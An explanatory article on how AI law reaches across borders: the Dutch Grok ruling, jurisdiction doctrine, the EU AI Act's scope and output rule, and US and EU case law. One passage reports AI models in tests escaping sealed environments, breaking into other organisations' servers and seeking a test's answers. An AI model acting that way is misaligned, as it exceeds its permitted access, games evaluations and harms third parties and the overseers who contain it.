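# The extraterritorial reach of AI governance: how AI law applies across borders

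## Territory, jurisdiction and the basic terms of the AI Act

The extraterritorial reach of AI governance is the extent to which one state's rules on artificial intelligence (AI) apply to persons or conduct outside its territory. It matters because AI systems rarely stay in one country, while courts, inspectors and police work mostly inside their own borders. A company can train a model in the United States, run it from data centres on three continents and sell access almost everywhere. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers some companies with no office in the EU. American export controls, data protection law and human rights treaties also have effects abroad, each through a different legal mechanism.

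A Dutch case from March 2026 raises most of the legal difficulties. X.AI, a company in Palo Alto, California, makes Grok, a chatbot that also generates images. Around 29 December 2025 Elon Musk, its chief executive, announced that users of the social network X could use Grok to edit pictures on the platform, and many people used the feature to digitally undress strangers. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to depict children. Offlimits, an Amsterdam foundation that works against online abuse, sued X.AI and the two companies behind X, one in Texas and one in Dublin.

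The defendants answered that new safeguards had solved the problem. On 9 March, the day their lawyers repeated this in writing, Offlimits got Grok to make a video of a real man undressing. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) then prohibited X.AI from generating or distributing images that undress people resident in the Netherlands without their consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for each day it fails to comply, up to €10 million.

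A Dutch judge gave orders to a Californian company about software that it develops and maintains in America. The case raises the questions of who may make rules for such a company, who may put it on trial, and who can make it obey.

### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Lawyers divide jurisdiction, a state's authority over a matter, into three kinds. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes this division from the Restatement (Fourth), an influential summary of American foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for a matter, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to try it in courts or tribunals, and jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience. Different limits apply to each, so a state can hold one without the others.

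Jurisdiction to prescribe rules is the easiest kind to extend across borders. International law requires a genuine connection between a state and what it regulates, usually territory or nationality. The Amsterdam judge applied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Dutch tort law, and the connection was clear enough because the people in the pictures live in the Netherlands. Some territorial links may be too weak. Ryngaert, for instance, doubts whether clearing a dollar payment through an American bank account should bring the whole transaction under American law. Several states can also have a genuine connection to the same conduct. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, lists parallel investigations of Grok or X by Ireland's data protection authority, the European Commission and the British regulator Ofcom.

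The Amsterdam judge had to do more work to establish jurisdiction to adjudicate. Under the GDPR, people can sue where they live, and X.AI's European privacy policy named X.AI as the controller (the party that decides why and how to process personal data) for Dutch residents. This covered the claims about undressed images of real people, but not those about sexual images of invented children, which need not involve anyone's personal data. For those, the judge relied on tort. Damage in the Netherlands was enough for jurisdiction over the Dublin company, and a Dutch procedural rule allowed the judge to hear the closely connected claims against the American companies too. None of the reasoning depended on where X.AI's servers were.

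X Corp., the Texan company, offers no service in the Netherlands, and the judge held that a Dutch court cannot decide whether X Corp. may distribute images of fictional people in other countries.

Enforcement stays territorial even when the rule being enforced does not. Two states can forbid the same fraud without interfering with each other, but Dutch bailiffs who seized computers in Palo Alto would be exercising Dutch state power on American soil. According to Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, a state that tries to enforce its law or hold a trial inside another state's territory raises the question of whether that other state consents. The same principles bind the EU, although it is not a state. Oxman also warns against drawing the lines too sharply, because a government may protest when a foreign state merely passes a statute or delivers a summons, since both carry an implied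 threat of enforcement.

A state can always use its powers at home, without sending officials abroad. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, as The Record reported. Malaysia restored access in January 2026 after X added safety measures, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), and the Philippines agreed to restore it after the developer pledged to remove its image-manipulation tools. It is hard to say how much any single block achieved, because many governments were pressing the company in the same weeks.

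A territorial order can also have effects abroad. Offlimits (2026) interprets its victory as a worldwide ban because Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives. The order protects only residents of the Netherlands. Still, if X.AI cannot tell where a pictured person lives, the safest way to avoid the penalty is to switch the function off for everybody. Any worldwide effect would therefore result from engineering and cost.

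### The AI Act as product law

The Amsterdam judge did not rely on the AI Act, which at that time contained no ban on undressing software. The Act is still the main text for what follows. Its territorial logic comes from an older branch of EU law, the safety rules for goods such as machinery and medical devices. Under those rules, a maker has to show that a product meets set requirements before selling it, sometimes with a certificate from an outside body, and national authorities can order a bad product off the market. The rules apply to any product that reaches the EU market, wherever it is made, including in a "third country", the EU's term for any non-member state.

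The Act therefore assigns duties by role. The definitions, which appear beside the amended scope rule in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, work as follows:

- A **provider** develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Giving the product away makes no difference.
- A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes.
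- **Placing on the market** means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business.
- **Putting into service** means supplying a system for first use to a deployer, or for the provider's own use, in the EU.

X.AI is the provider of Grok. A Rotterdam advertising agency that makes campaign pictures with Grok is a deployer. A teenager who uses it at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate is neither, though criminal law may well apply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #3* (2024) describes three further roles. Importers are based in the EU and bring in systems under a non-EU company's name. Authorised representatives are also based in the EU and have a provider's written mandate to act for it. Distributors are anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available on the EU market, wherever they are based. Authorities can turn to importers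 and representatives when the provider is out of reach.

The definitions also separate models from systems. A model is the trained component, and a system is the working product around it, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters. Only systems can be put into service. A model comes under the Act by being placed on the market, so it is less clear whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses only in-house.

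### Risk tiers

For AI systems, the duties depend mostly on the use. The strictest rules ban certain practices outright, such as manipulating people harmfully or scoring them in ways that threaten their rights. After the Grok affair, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation usually called the AI Omnibus, added bans covering systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the new rules by marketing a system intended to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer is liable only for using a system to make such material.

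The new ban on intimate images applies to a wider territory than the Amsterdam order because it protects the whole EU market. But it prohibits less content, since it covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. It does not reach a fake picture of a real woman in a bikini, whereas the Dutch order extends to partial undressing.

High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. Some are stand-alone systems in a listed use, such as assessing visa applications. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, or are such products themselves. Their providers must manage risk and quality, keep extensive documentation and carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the requirements, as in product law. A system in a listed use can fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk, but the provider must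 document its reasons before marketing the system.

The next set of duties concerns transparency: chatbots must be identified as machines, deepfakes must be labeled, and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems. The Act requires very little for all other systems beyond supporting the AI literacy of staff.

### General-purpose models and the systemic-risk threshold

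Tiers based on use work well for a visa-scoring tool but poorly for a model such as the one behind Grok, because the same model may write poems in one product and screen job applicants in another. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of such a model must document it for authorities and the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

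Providers of models with systemic risk must also address dangers of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would reach that total in just under twelve days at full speed. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the class despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it can change the threshold itself.

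Computation counts toward the AI Act's training-compute threshold wherever it takes place, whether in Texas or Bavaria, and the provider's duties begin when it places the model on the EU market.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models. It also supervises most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, and systems inside the largest online platforms. For example, it supervises Grok because X.AI supplies both the model and the chatbot. National authorities supervise most other systems.

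### The timetable

The EU scheduled the AI Act to take effect in stages, but Parliament and the Council used the AI Omnibus to postpone the high-risk rules because technical standards and many national authorities were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules would have started.

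| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce the model duties; transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; machine-readable marking for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
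| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

A high-risk system put on the market before the rules for it start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A visa-scoring tool that a ministry buys in 2027 could therefore run for about three years before the high-risk duties apply to it.

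### Four directions of reach

Cross-border cases differ in what crosses the border and which way it goes, and the legal difficulty moves accordingly.

In the Grok pattern, a foreign system affects people inside a state's territory. The state where the harm occurs usually has a good claim to regulate it but limited power over the company. Article 2(1) of the AI Act covers foreign providers who place systems or models on the EU market. It also covers providers and deployers abroad when their system's output is used in the EU (the output rule).

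When **domestic systems affect people outside the EU**, courts can enforce the law against those responsible, but it is doubtful whether the Act protects the people affected. If an EU country's consulate in Nairobi uses AI to score a visa application, the responsible authority answers to courts at home. Yet Article 2(1) mentions affected persons only where they are in the EU, and the applicant is in Kenya.

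A European firm that sells face-recognition software to a foreign police force may never place it on the EU market, so the state's best chance to intervene is through export licensing, before delivery. The US government has used the same kind of power over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

AI systems can also **cross borders by their own actions**. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a security test. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations after a setup error left them with live internet access. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports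 that Google's Gemini did much the same to three companies in May 2026 while an outside firm was testing it. The victim of such a break-in need not be in the same country as the developer. Nobody had sold the victims anything or applied for an export licence, so rules that depend on a sale or a shipment are hard to apply. The AI Act excludes testing before release unless it happens in real-world conditions, and a supposedly sealed test with a working internet connection does not fit clearly into either category.

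## How courts decide whether a law reaches conduct abroad

No general treaty sets out when a state may regulate what people do in another country. The limits come from customary international law, the practices that states follow because they regard them as law. It recognizes a few grounds for regulation. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens within its borders, including an act that only starts or finishes there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. The protective principle allows it to punish foreigners for acts abroad against the state itself, such as forging its currency or plotting against its security. The effects doctrine allows it to regulate foreigners' conduct abroad that causes harm inside its territory. This last ground is the most contested and matters most for an AI service run from another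 continent.

### The Lotus judgment

Arguments about these grounds usually start with the case of the *Lotus*, a French mail steamer that cut a Turkish collier in two in the Aegean on 2 August 1926, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

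France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. In 1927 the judges agreed with Turkey, because restrictions on the independence of states cannot be "presumed". A state may not exercise power on another state's territory without permission, but within its own territory it has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws and courts to people and acts abroad.

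The judges also gave a narrower reason, based on territory. The deaths occurred on a Turkish ship, which they equated with Turkish territory, and courts in many countries already treated an offence as committed at home if its effects took place there. The judges left open whether Turkey could have prosecuted Demons merely because the victims were Turkish.

The judges in the *Lotus* case split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided it. In *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, the Dutch judge reasoned from the independence of states that no domestic law can bind anyone outside the national territory, though he noted a tendency to make an exception for offences against a state's own security or credit. Treaties have since reversed the result for collisions. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the accused officer's own state may prosecute.

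Lawyers still disagree about the passage in *Lotus* on wide discretion. Ryngaert's requirement of a genuine connection is closer to the prevailing modern view, and in 2002 three judges of the International Court of Justice described the passage as the high-water mark of a laissez-faire period that had since passed. No international court has overruled it, however. The disagreement matters in close cases where no clear rule exists, because it determines who loses. If the passage still holds, a company that objects to a foreign AI law has to find a rule prohibiting it; otherwise, the regulator has to show a connection. In practice, regulators nearly always claim a connection, and the argument is about whether it is strong enough.

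### The American test

US courts presume that Congress did not intend a statute to apply abroad unless the statute clearly indicates otherwise, even when international law may allow it to. This presumption against extraterritoriality is more than two centuries old, but its present form began with the US Supreme Court's decision in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010). Foreign investors had sued an Australian bank. Part of the alleged fraud took place in Florida, but the share transactions took place in Australia.

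The justices found no sign that the fraud provision in American securities law applied abroad. They then considered whether the events in Florida made the case domestic anyway. That depended on the provision's "focus", meaning what Congress was chiefly concerned with. The justices decided that the focus was the transaction, not the deception, so the investors lost. Congress responded within weeks. It authorised the government and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but not private investors, to sue over foreign transactions, according to a University of Virginia commentary, *Morrison v. Nat’l Australia Bank Ltd*.

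The U.S. Supreme Court's *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016) turned this reasoning into a test with two steps:

1. Does the statute give a clear, affirmative indication that it applies abroad? If it does, it applies as far as Congress provided, and the court has no need to look for a focus.
2. If it does not, what is the statute's focus, and where did the conduct relevant to that focus take place? If it took place in the United States, the statute applies even if other conduct happened abroad. If it took place abroad, the claim fails, whatever else happened in the United States.

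The European Community, the EU's predecessor, sued the tobacco company RJR Nabisco under RICO, a racketeering statute, alleging that it had harmed state-owned cigarette businesses in Europe through a scheme to launder drug money through cigarette purchases. RICO applies to a list of other crimes, including a money-laundering offence that expressly covers US nationals abroad. The justices agreed that this was a clear indication at step one, so RICO's criminal provisions apply abroad as far as the listed crimes do. By four votes to three, however, they found no such indication in the part of RICO that lets private parties sue for damages. Private plaintiffs must therefore show an injury to their business or property in the United States. As a result, prosecutors can use RICO against some foreign schemes for which victims abroad cannot claim damages.

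Seven years later, the U.S. Supreme Court made the test stricter in *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023). Hetronic, an American company, makes radio remote controls for construction equipment. A former distributor, Abitron, sold products under Hetronic's brand, mostly in Europe, and a jury awarded Hetronic about $96 million for sales worldwide. The Court set aside the judgment upholding the award. At step one, it held that the trademark statute does not apply abroad merely because it covers all commerce that Congress may lawfully regulate. At step two, the parties disagreed about whether the statute's focus was the infringing use of the trademark or the confusion of consumers. Five justices held that the answer made no difference, because the statute prohibits the "use in commerce" of someone else's trademark, and that use must take place in the United States.

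The other four justices agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning. Justice Sotomayor, writing for them, would have applied the statute wherever the thing Congress cared about was found in the United States, so confusion among American consumers would have been enough. The majority answered that the statute would then cover any foreign conduct likely to confuse people in America.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) traces the change to two words in the *RJR Nabisco* test, "conduct relevant". In that case the justices looked only at where the injury occurred. Justice Alito, who wrote the opinion, relied on the phrase in a later opinion to require conduct in the United States as well. The objection to this requirement is reasonable, because when Congress legislates against a harm, requiring domestic conduct can exclude cases that Congress wanted to cover. *RJR Nabisco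 and the Runaway Canon* reports a related complaint by the law professor Lea Brilmayer that Congress must say emphatically at step one that a law applies abroad, while judges at step two choose the law's focus with little to guide them.

Congress can draft a law so that courts don't have to decide whether it reaches conduct abroad. The effects doctrine, under which a state may impose liability for conduct abroad that has consequences at home, is largely American. A US appeals court adopted it in the *Alcoa* antitrust case of 1945, and a 1982 statute covers foreign commerce with a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" in the United States.

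### The European route

The Court of Justice of the EU applies no presumption against extraterritorial reach. It works out the scope of an EU rule from the rule's text and purpose, then checks that international law allows that scope. Much of the case law concerns competition, because the treaty ban on cartels protects competition within the common market but does not specify where the companies must be located.

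In *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), usually called *Wood Pulp*, the Court of Justice of the EU reviewed fines that the Commission had imposed on producers in Finland, the United States and Canada for coordinating their prices. The practice affected about 60% of the pulp consumed in the Community. The producers argued that international law forbids a regulator to act against conduct abroad merely because of its economic repercussions at home. The court avoided this argument by distinguishing a cartel agreement from its implementation. It held that jurisdiction depended on where the agreement was implemented, because companies could escape the ban by meeting elsewhere if the place of agreement counted. These producers had implemented their agreement in the Community by selling to buyers there at coordinated prices, and it made no difference whether they had a branch or an agent there. The court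 could therefore treat this as ordinary territorial jurisdiction.

The implementation test does not cover a company that sells nothing in Europe but still damages the market there. In *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU added a second basis for jurisdiction in such cases, the qualified effects test. Intel had given computer makers rebates for buying all or nearly all their processors from it, and had paid some to delay or cancel products with chips from its rival AMD. Its agreements with the Chinese manufacturer Lenovo concerned processors for delivery in China. Intel argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction over these agreements and that their effects in Europe were negligible anyway.

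In Intel v Commission, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU competition law applies when it is foreseeable that conduct will have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, and that probable effects are enough. The court assessed Intel's agreements with Lenovo as part of a wider strategy to keep AMD out of the most important sales channels everywhere, including Europe, rather than on their own. This makes the test easier to meet than its wording suggests, because a small deal counts as part of a larger plan. Intel won a new hearing on other grounds, and the EU's General Court later annulled the €1.06 billion fine, but the ruling on jurisdiction still stands.

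Physical presence in a territory can also be a sufficient connection. Under a scheme that applied from 2012, the EU required airlines to hold emission allowances for every flight that landed at or left an EU airport. It counted emissions from the whole flight, including the part over the ocean or other countries. American carriers objected that this regulated foreign airspace, but the Court of Justice of the EU upheld the scheme in *Air Transport Association of America and Others* (2011), or *ATAA*. It reasoned that an aircraft at an EU airport is fully subject to EU law, and that the EU may make access to its territory conditional on meeting its environmental goals. The scheme did not apply to flights that only passed over Europe. The court reviewed the scheme's compliance with customary international law only for manifest errors, because customary law is less precise than a treaty.

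*ATAA* is an important precedent for AI law because it lets the EU attach conditions to market entry that depend on events abroad, much as the AI Act counts training computation done in Texas. It is also a warning that other countries may resist such conditions. The United States passed a law allowing its government to forbid American airlines to take part in the scheme, China told its airlines not to comply, and the EU suspended the scheme for flights to and from countries outside Europe.

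A company can be subject to EU law without having to apply it worldwide. When people successfully invoked the "right to be forgotten", Google removed links about them from only the European versions of its search engine, and France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined it €100,000. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that EU data protection law covered Google, because its French subsidiary sold the advertising that paid for the search engine. But the court held that EU law did not require Google to remove the links from every version worldwide. It reasoned that many countries do not recognise the right, that the balance between privacy and access to information varies, and that nothing in the legislation showed an intention to impose the European balance on other countries. Google still had to remove the links from all the EU versions and seriously discourage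 people in Europe from getting round the removal.

The ruling limited what the law required but left the EU's powers largely intact. The judges accepted that the EU could require worldwide removal by law, because links that people read abroad can harm someone in Europe. National authorities may also order it in a particular case after weighing the rights involved. Zalnieriute (2020) stresses this point against the common view that Google had simply won. According to Chambers' *ECJ confirms territorial limitations of the right to be forgotten*, the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had warned that less democratic governments could use worldwide removal as a precedent for censorship.

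### Article 3 of the GDPR

The data protection law in that case, now the GDPR, has its own territorial rule, and later legislators have often started from it. Article 3 covers the processing of personal data in three main situations:

- **Establishment.** The processing takes place in the context of the activities of a controller's or processor's establishment in the EU. (A processor handles data on a controller's behalf.) The computers can be anywhere. In Google's case an office that sold advertising was enough, because the search engine and the advertising sales depended on each other.
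- **Targeting.** A company without an EU establishment processes data about people who are in the EU, in connection with offering them goods or services, paid or free. It must be apparent that the company envisages serving people there.
- **Monitoring.** A company without an EU establishment processes data in connection with monitoring people's behaviour, as far as that behaviour takes place in the EU. The recitals, the explanatory text at the start of the law, mention tracking people online and profiling them to make decisions about them or predict their preferences.

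Article 3 of the GDPR also covers places where a member state's law applies under international law, such as its embassies and consulates. Neither targeting nor monitoring depends on citizenship, so the GDPR protects an American tourist in Rome but generally not an Italian living in Chicago.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies nearly the same two tests to foreign companies: whether they provide products or services to people in China, or analyse the behaviour of people there. Brazil's data protection law also covers data collected in Brazil. The AI Act departs from this model. Its reach depends on whether a provider places a system on the EU market and, under the output rule, on where people use the system's results.

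### One service under three tests

Suppose a company in Singapore scores prospective tenants. A landlord sends a name, and the company returns a number that predicts whether the person will pay the rent. The company has no office, staff or servers in the United States or the EU.

The first example is a US statute that bans misleading tenant scores and does not mention foreign conduct. A court would find no clear indication at step one that it applies abroad, and its wording would matter a lot at step two. If the statute prohibits *compiling* a misleading score, the conduct took place in Singapore and the claim fails, even though the person who lost the flat lives in Chicago. If it prohibits *supplying* one, the tenant can argue that the company did so in Chicago, where the landlord received it. Under Justice Sotomayor's approach, a statute focused on protecting tenants would apply in both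 cases. A real tenant might do better, because Congress has written some laws to cover foreseeable injury. The Federal Trade Commission Act, for example, covers unfair or deceptive practices in foreign commerce that are likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States.

If the landlord and tenant were in Lyon and the Court of Justice applied its competition tests to a similar EU ban, it would probably find that the company implemented its conduct in the EU by selling scores to a customer there. If a landlord in Geneva bought a score on the Lyon tenant, there would be no sale in the EU, so the ban would apply only if the scoring had foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. One refused flat would hardly meet that test, though systematic scoring of people across France might.

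The GDPR gives a third result. The company has no EU establishment, and the targeting rule fits badly because the company offers its service to landlords, not to the tenants whose data it processes. The monitoring rule fits well if the company follows people's payments and online activity to build a profile, even when the landlord is in Geneva, because the tenant's behaviour took place in France. But if the company only analyses documents that the landlord uploads, it is doubtful whether it monitors anyone. The landlord in Lyon would still have to comply with the GDPR, so the tenant could complain about the landlord, though the company may have made the mistake.

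| Situation | US statute silent on foreign conduct | EU competition tests, applied by analogy | GDPR, as applied to the scoring company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord in the same country as the tenant; score based on tracking | Applies if the banned act is supplying the score, probably not if it is compiling it | Applies: sale to a local customer | Applies: monitoring |
| Landlord in the same country; score based only on uploaded documents | Same result | Applies: sale to a local customer | Doubtful |
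| Landlord abroad; score based on tracking | Probably does not apply | Applies only if the effects are foreseeable, immediate and substantial | Applies to behaviour in the EU |

The harm to the tenant is the same in every row. The results differ because the American test depends on an act, the competition-law tests on a sale or a market effect, and the GDPR on a relationship between the company and the people whose data it uses.

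### The dispute over legitimacy

Regulators defend this reach mainly with the argument from *Wood Pulp*. If a rule depended on where a company made its decisions, companies would make them elsewhere, and local competitors who obeyed the rule would lose business to those who did not. The argument is especially strong for AI because a provider can move a server or a legal seat far more easily than a pulp producer can move a mill.

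Critics appeal to comity, the respect that states owe each other's laws and interests. The European Commission has made this argument itself, telling the U.S. Supreme Court in *Abitron* that policing trademark infringement in Germany would be "unseemly" and "meddling in extraterritorial affairs". Six years earlier it had defended its own jurisdiction over deals between Intel, an American company, and a Chinese company for chips delivered in China. The positions are compatible, because Intel's strategy threatened competition in Europe while many of Abitron's sales never reached the American market. The Court of Justice, however, has given comity little independent weight. In *Wood Pulp* it dismissed the comity argument in one sentence, saying it merely repeated the challenge to jurisdiction. Ortiz Blanco and Azofra Parrondo (2017), two competition lawyers, returned to comity after *Intel*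 and admitted they had more questions than answers.

Objections based on foreseeability are fairer in some cases than in others. An airline chooses to fly to Frankfurt, and a pulp producer knows where its customers are. But a developer whose model reaches Europe through a chain of other companies may not know who uses it or whom it affects. An effects test without a real foreseeability requirement would make that developer answerable wherever its model had effects. *Intel* leaves some doubt about how demanding the requirement is, because it accepts probable effects and looks at a company's strategy as a whole.

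Companies face conflicting duties less often than they suggest, at least if a conflict means that one state requires what another forbids. The American pulp exporters pointed out that US law exempted export cartels from antitrust rules, but it did not require anyone to form a cartel, so they could obey both legal systems. The US authorities had also raised no objection when the Commission consulted them. Intel's worry that several authorities might punish the same conduct is harder to dismiss, because complying with one authority's rules does not stop another from punishing the company.

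### The Brussels effect

A company that faces one strict law and one lax law can often satisfy both by following the strict one everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012 and developed the idea in a 2020 book of the same name. It can happen without a court ruling. Bradford expects it when the EU market is too large to abandon, EU regulators can enforce their rules, those rules are stricter than rules elsewhere, they target something that cannot move away (such as consumers, rather than capital), and making one strict version is cheaper than making two versions. Foreign legislators may then copy the EU rules, sometimes because their own exporters already comply.

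How far a country's AI law affects users abroad depends mostly on how much it costs developers to make separate versions. Developers are unlikely to train a frontier model twice, so European duties on safety testing can affect the one model that everybody uses. They can cheaply vary filters, features and launch dates by country. Google already varied its search results this way during the *CNIL* case, by estimating each user's location and showing the results for that country.

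The evidence that companies apply European AI rules worldwide is mixed so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, and any risk assessment they carry out under it also benefits users elsewhere. But OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the AI Act became law, so it is hard to say how much the EU changed. Meta refused to sign, and instead of adopting European rules worldwide, it excludes developers based in the EU from its licences for Llama models that handle images as well as text. In January 2026, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, but that X would block the generation of such images only in places where they are illegal.

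The clearest recent parallel in legislation is South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. It sets special duties for "high-impact" systems and applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. That scope is closer to an effects test than the wording of the EU AI Act.

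## When the AI Act applies to companies outside the EU

The AI Act could apply to a Singapore company that scores tenants and has no presence in Europe once a landlord in Lyon relies on one of its scores. Whether it does depends on Article 2(1), which lists in points (a) to (g) the companies and people to whom the Act applies. Parliament and the Council amended other parts of the Act in 2026 but did not change this list, as the marked-up text on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows.

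| Point | Triggering fact | Whom it binds | Systems or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Placing a system or model on the EU market, or putting a system into service in the EU | Providers anywhere | Both |
| (b) | Using a system while established or located in the EU | Deployers in the EU | Systems |
| (c) | Use of a system's output in the EU | Providers and deployers in third countries | Systems |
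| (d) | Importing or distributing a system | Importers and distributors | Systems |
| (e) | Marketing a system, or putting it into service, together with one's own product and under one's own name | Product manufacturers | Systems |
| (f) | Acting for a provider that has no establishment in the EU | Authorised representatives | Both |
| (g) | Being in the EU and affected | Nobody; it concerns people whom the Act protects | Not stated |

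Most foreign AI companies that come under the Act do so through point (a). For example, a provider in San Francisco that sells chatbot subscriptions in Spain places a system on the EU market. The European Commission accepts that an open-source release can also count as placing on the market.

The rules for general-purpose models apply only through point (a), and they bind only the provider and its representative in the EU. An employer that buys its staff licences for a model has no duties under them. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant, which roughly means that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A firm in Dubai could therefore lightly adapt an American model that is already on the EU market and sell the result in Italy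 without taking on the model duties, though it might have duties for any system it builds around the model.

Developers cannot avoid the model rules by selling only finished products. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own system, and then markets the system or puts it into service, has also placed the model on the market (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*).

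Point (b) depends on where the deployer is, regardless of where the developer is. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign AI company whose engineers in the EU use a coding agent it built overseas. Pistillo thinks the engineers could qualify as deployers, although the definition refers to whoever has authority over the use, which would normally be their employer. The location of the people affected does not matter either, at least on the wording. A Belgian company that uses an AI system to rate warehouse workers in Morocco is a deployer in the EU.

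Points (d) and (e) do not mention territory because other provisions, such as the definitions of importer and distributor, supply the link to the EU. Freshfields notes that both roles exist only for AI systems, not for models. The Act does not define "product manufacturer", but Yusifli (2024), in *The 'Bouncing Ball' Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explains that manufacturers take on a provider's duties if they sell a high-risk system with their product under their own name. A Turkish lift maker that fits another company's AI safety component and sells the lift in Greece could take on these duties.

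### The output rule

Points (a) and (b) leave a gap. Suppose a health insurer in Dublin sends its customers' data to a contractor in Manila, which runs the data through an AI system and returns a risk rating for each customer. The contractor has not supplied the system to anyone in the EU, so point (a) does not apply. The insurer never operates the system, so it is doubtful whether the insurer is a deployer under point (b). A system that would have been high-risk in Dublin could fall outside the Act because it runs in Manila.

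Point (c), the output rule, is meant to close this gap. Its only condition is that "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The legislators explained in *Recital 22* that they wanted to prevent circumvention of the Act and protect people in the EU. Their example is an EU company that contracts out an activity to a company abroad, much like the Dublin insurer.

"Output" covers predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, so the contractor's rating is an output even if an employee in Dublin checks it and sometimes overrules it.

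The output rule covers AI systems but not general-purpose models. Suppose a Canadian developer blocks European users from both its model and its chatbot, and an advertising agency in Toronto uses the chatbot to write a campaign for a Spanish airline. Because the airline uses the chatbot's output in Spain, the rule may cover the developer as the chatbot's provider and the agency as its deployer. The developer might then have to put machine-readable marks on the chatbot's text. But it would not have the Act's duties for model providers, because it has put neither the model nor the chatbot on the EU market. A developer can therefore keep a frontier model outside the Act's model rules by keeping it off the EU market, even if Europeans read its output every day.

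The rule also fits awkwardly with duties written for products on sale. According to the European Commission, providers of high-risk systems must complete the conformity assessment before they place the system on the market or put it into service. A provider that comes under the Act only because its system's output is used in the EU does neither there, so it has no obvious deadline. The first use of the output in the EU would be a sensible deadline, but the provider may not see it coming. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) describes the same difficulty for developers, who have to anticipate while building a system whether someone will later use its results in the EU. The duty to appoint an authorised representative has a similar problem, because it arises before a provider makes a high-risk system available on the EU market, according to William Fry's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial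 Reach of the AI Act*.

Article 2(4) exempts third-country public authorities, such as police, and international organisations when they use AI in law enforcement or judicial cooperation with a member state, provided that the country or organisation offers adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Under Recital 22, the European authorities that use the results remain accountable under EU law.

### Whether the use must be intended

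Recital 22 limits the output rule to output that is "intended to be used in the Union", but Article 2(1)(c) does not. The difference matters a great deal to companies that never meant to do business in Europe.

Hickman and Harper, lawyers at White & Case, give an example in *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope*. A British design company uses an AI image generator to make a logo for a customer in Morocco, who later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. Read literally, the Act applies to the design company, because the company is a deployer and the logo is an output used in the EU. The Act would apply even if the customer had broken a contract that prohibited using the logo in Europe. Hickman and Harper conclude that any organisation that provides or uses AI anywhere in the world could come under the Act because of things it cannot control.

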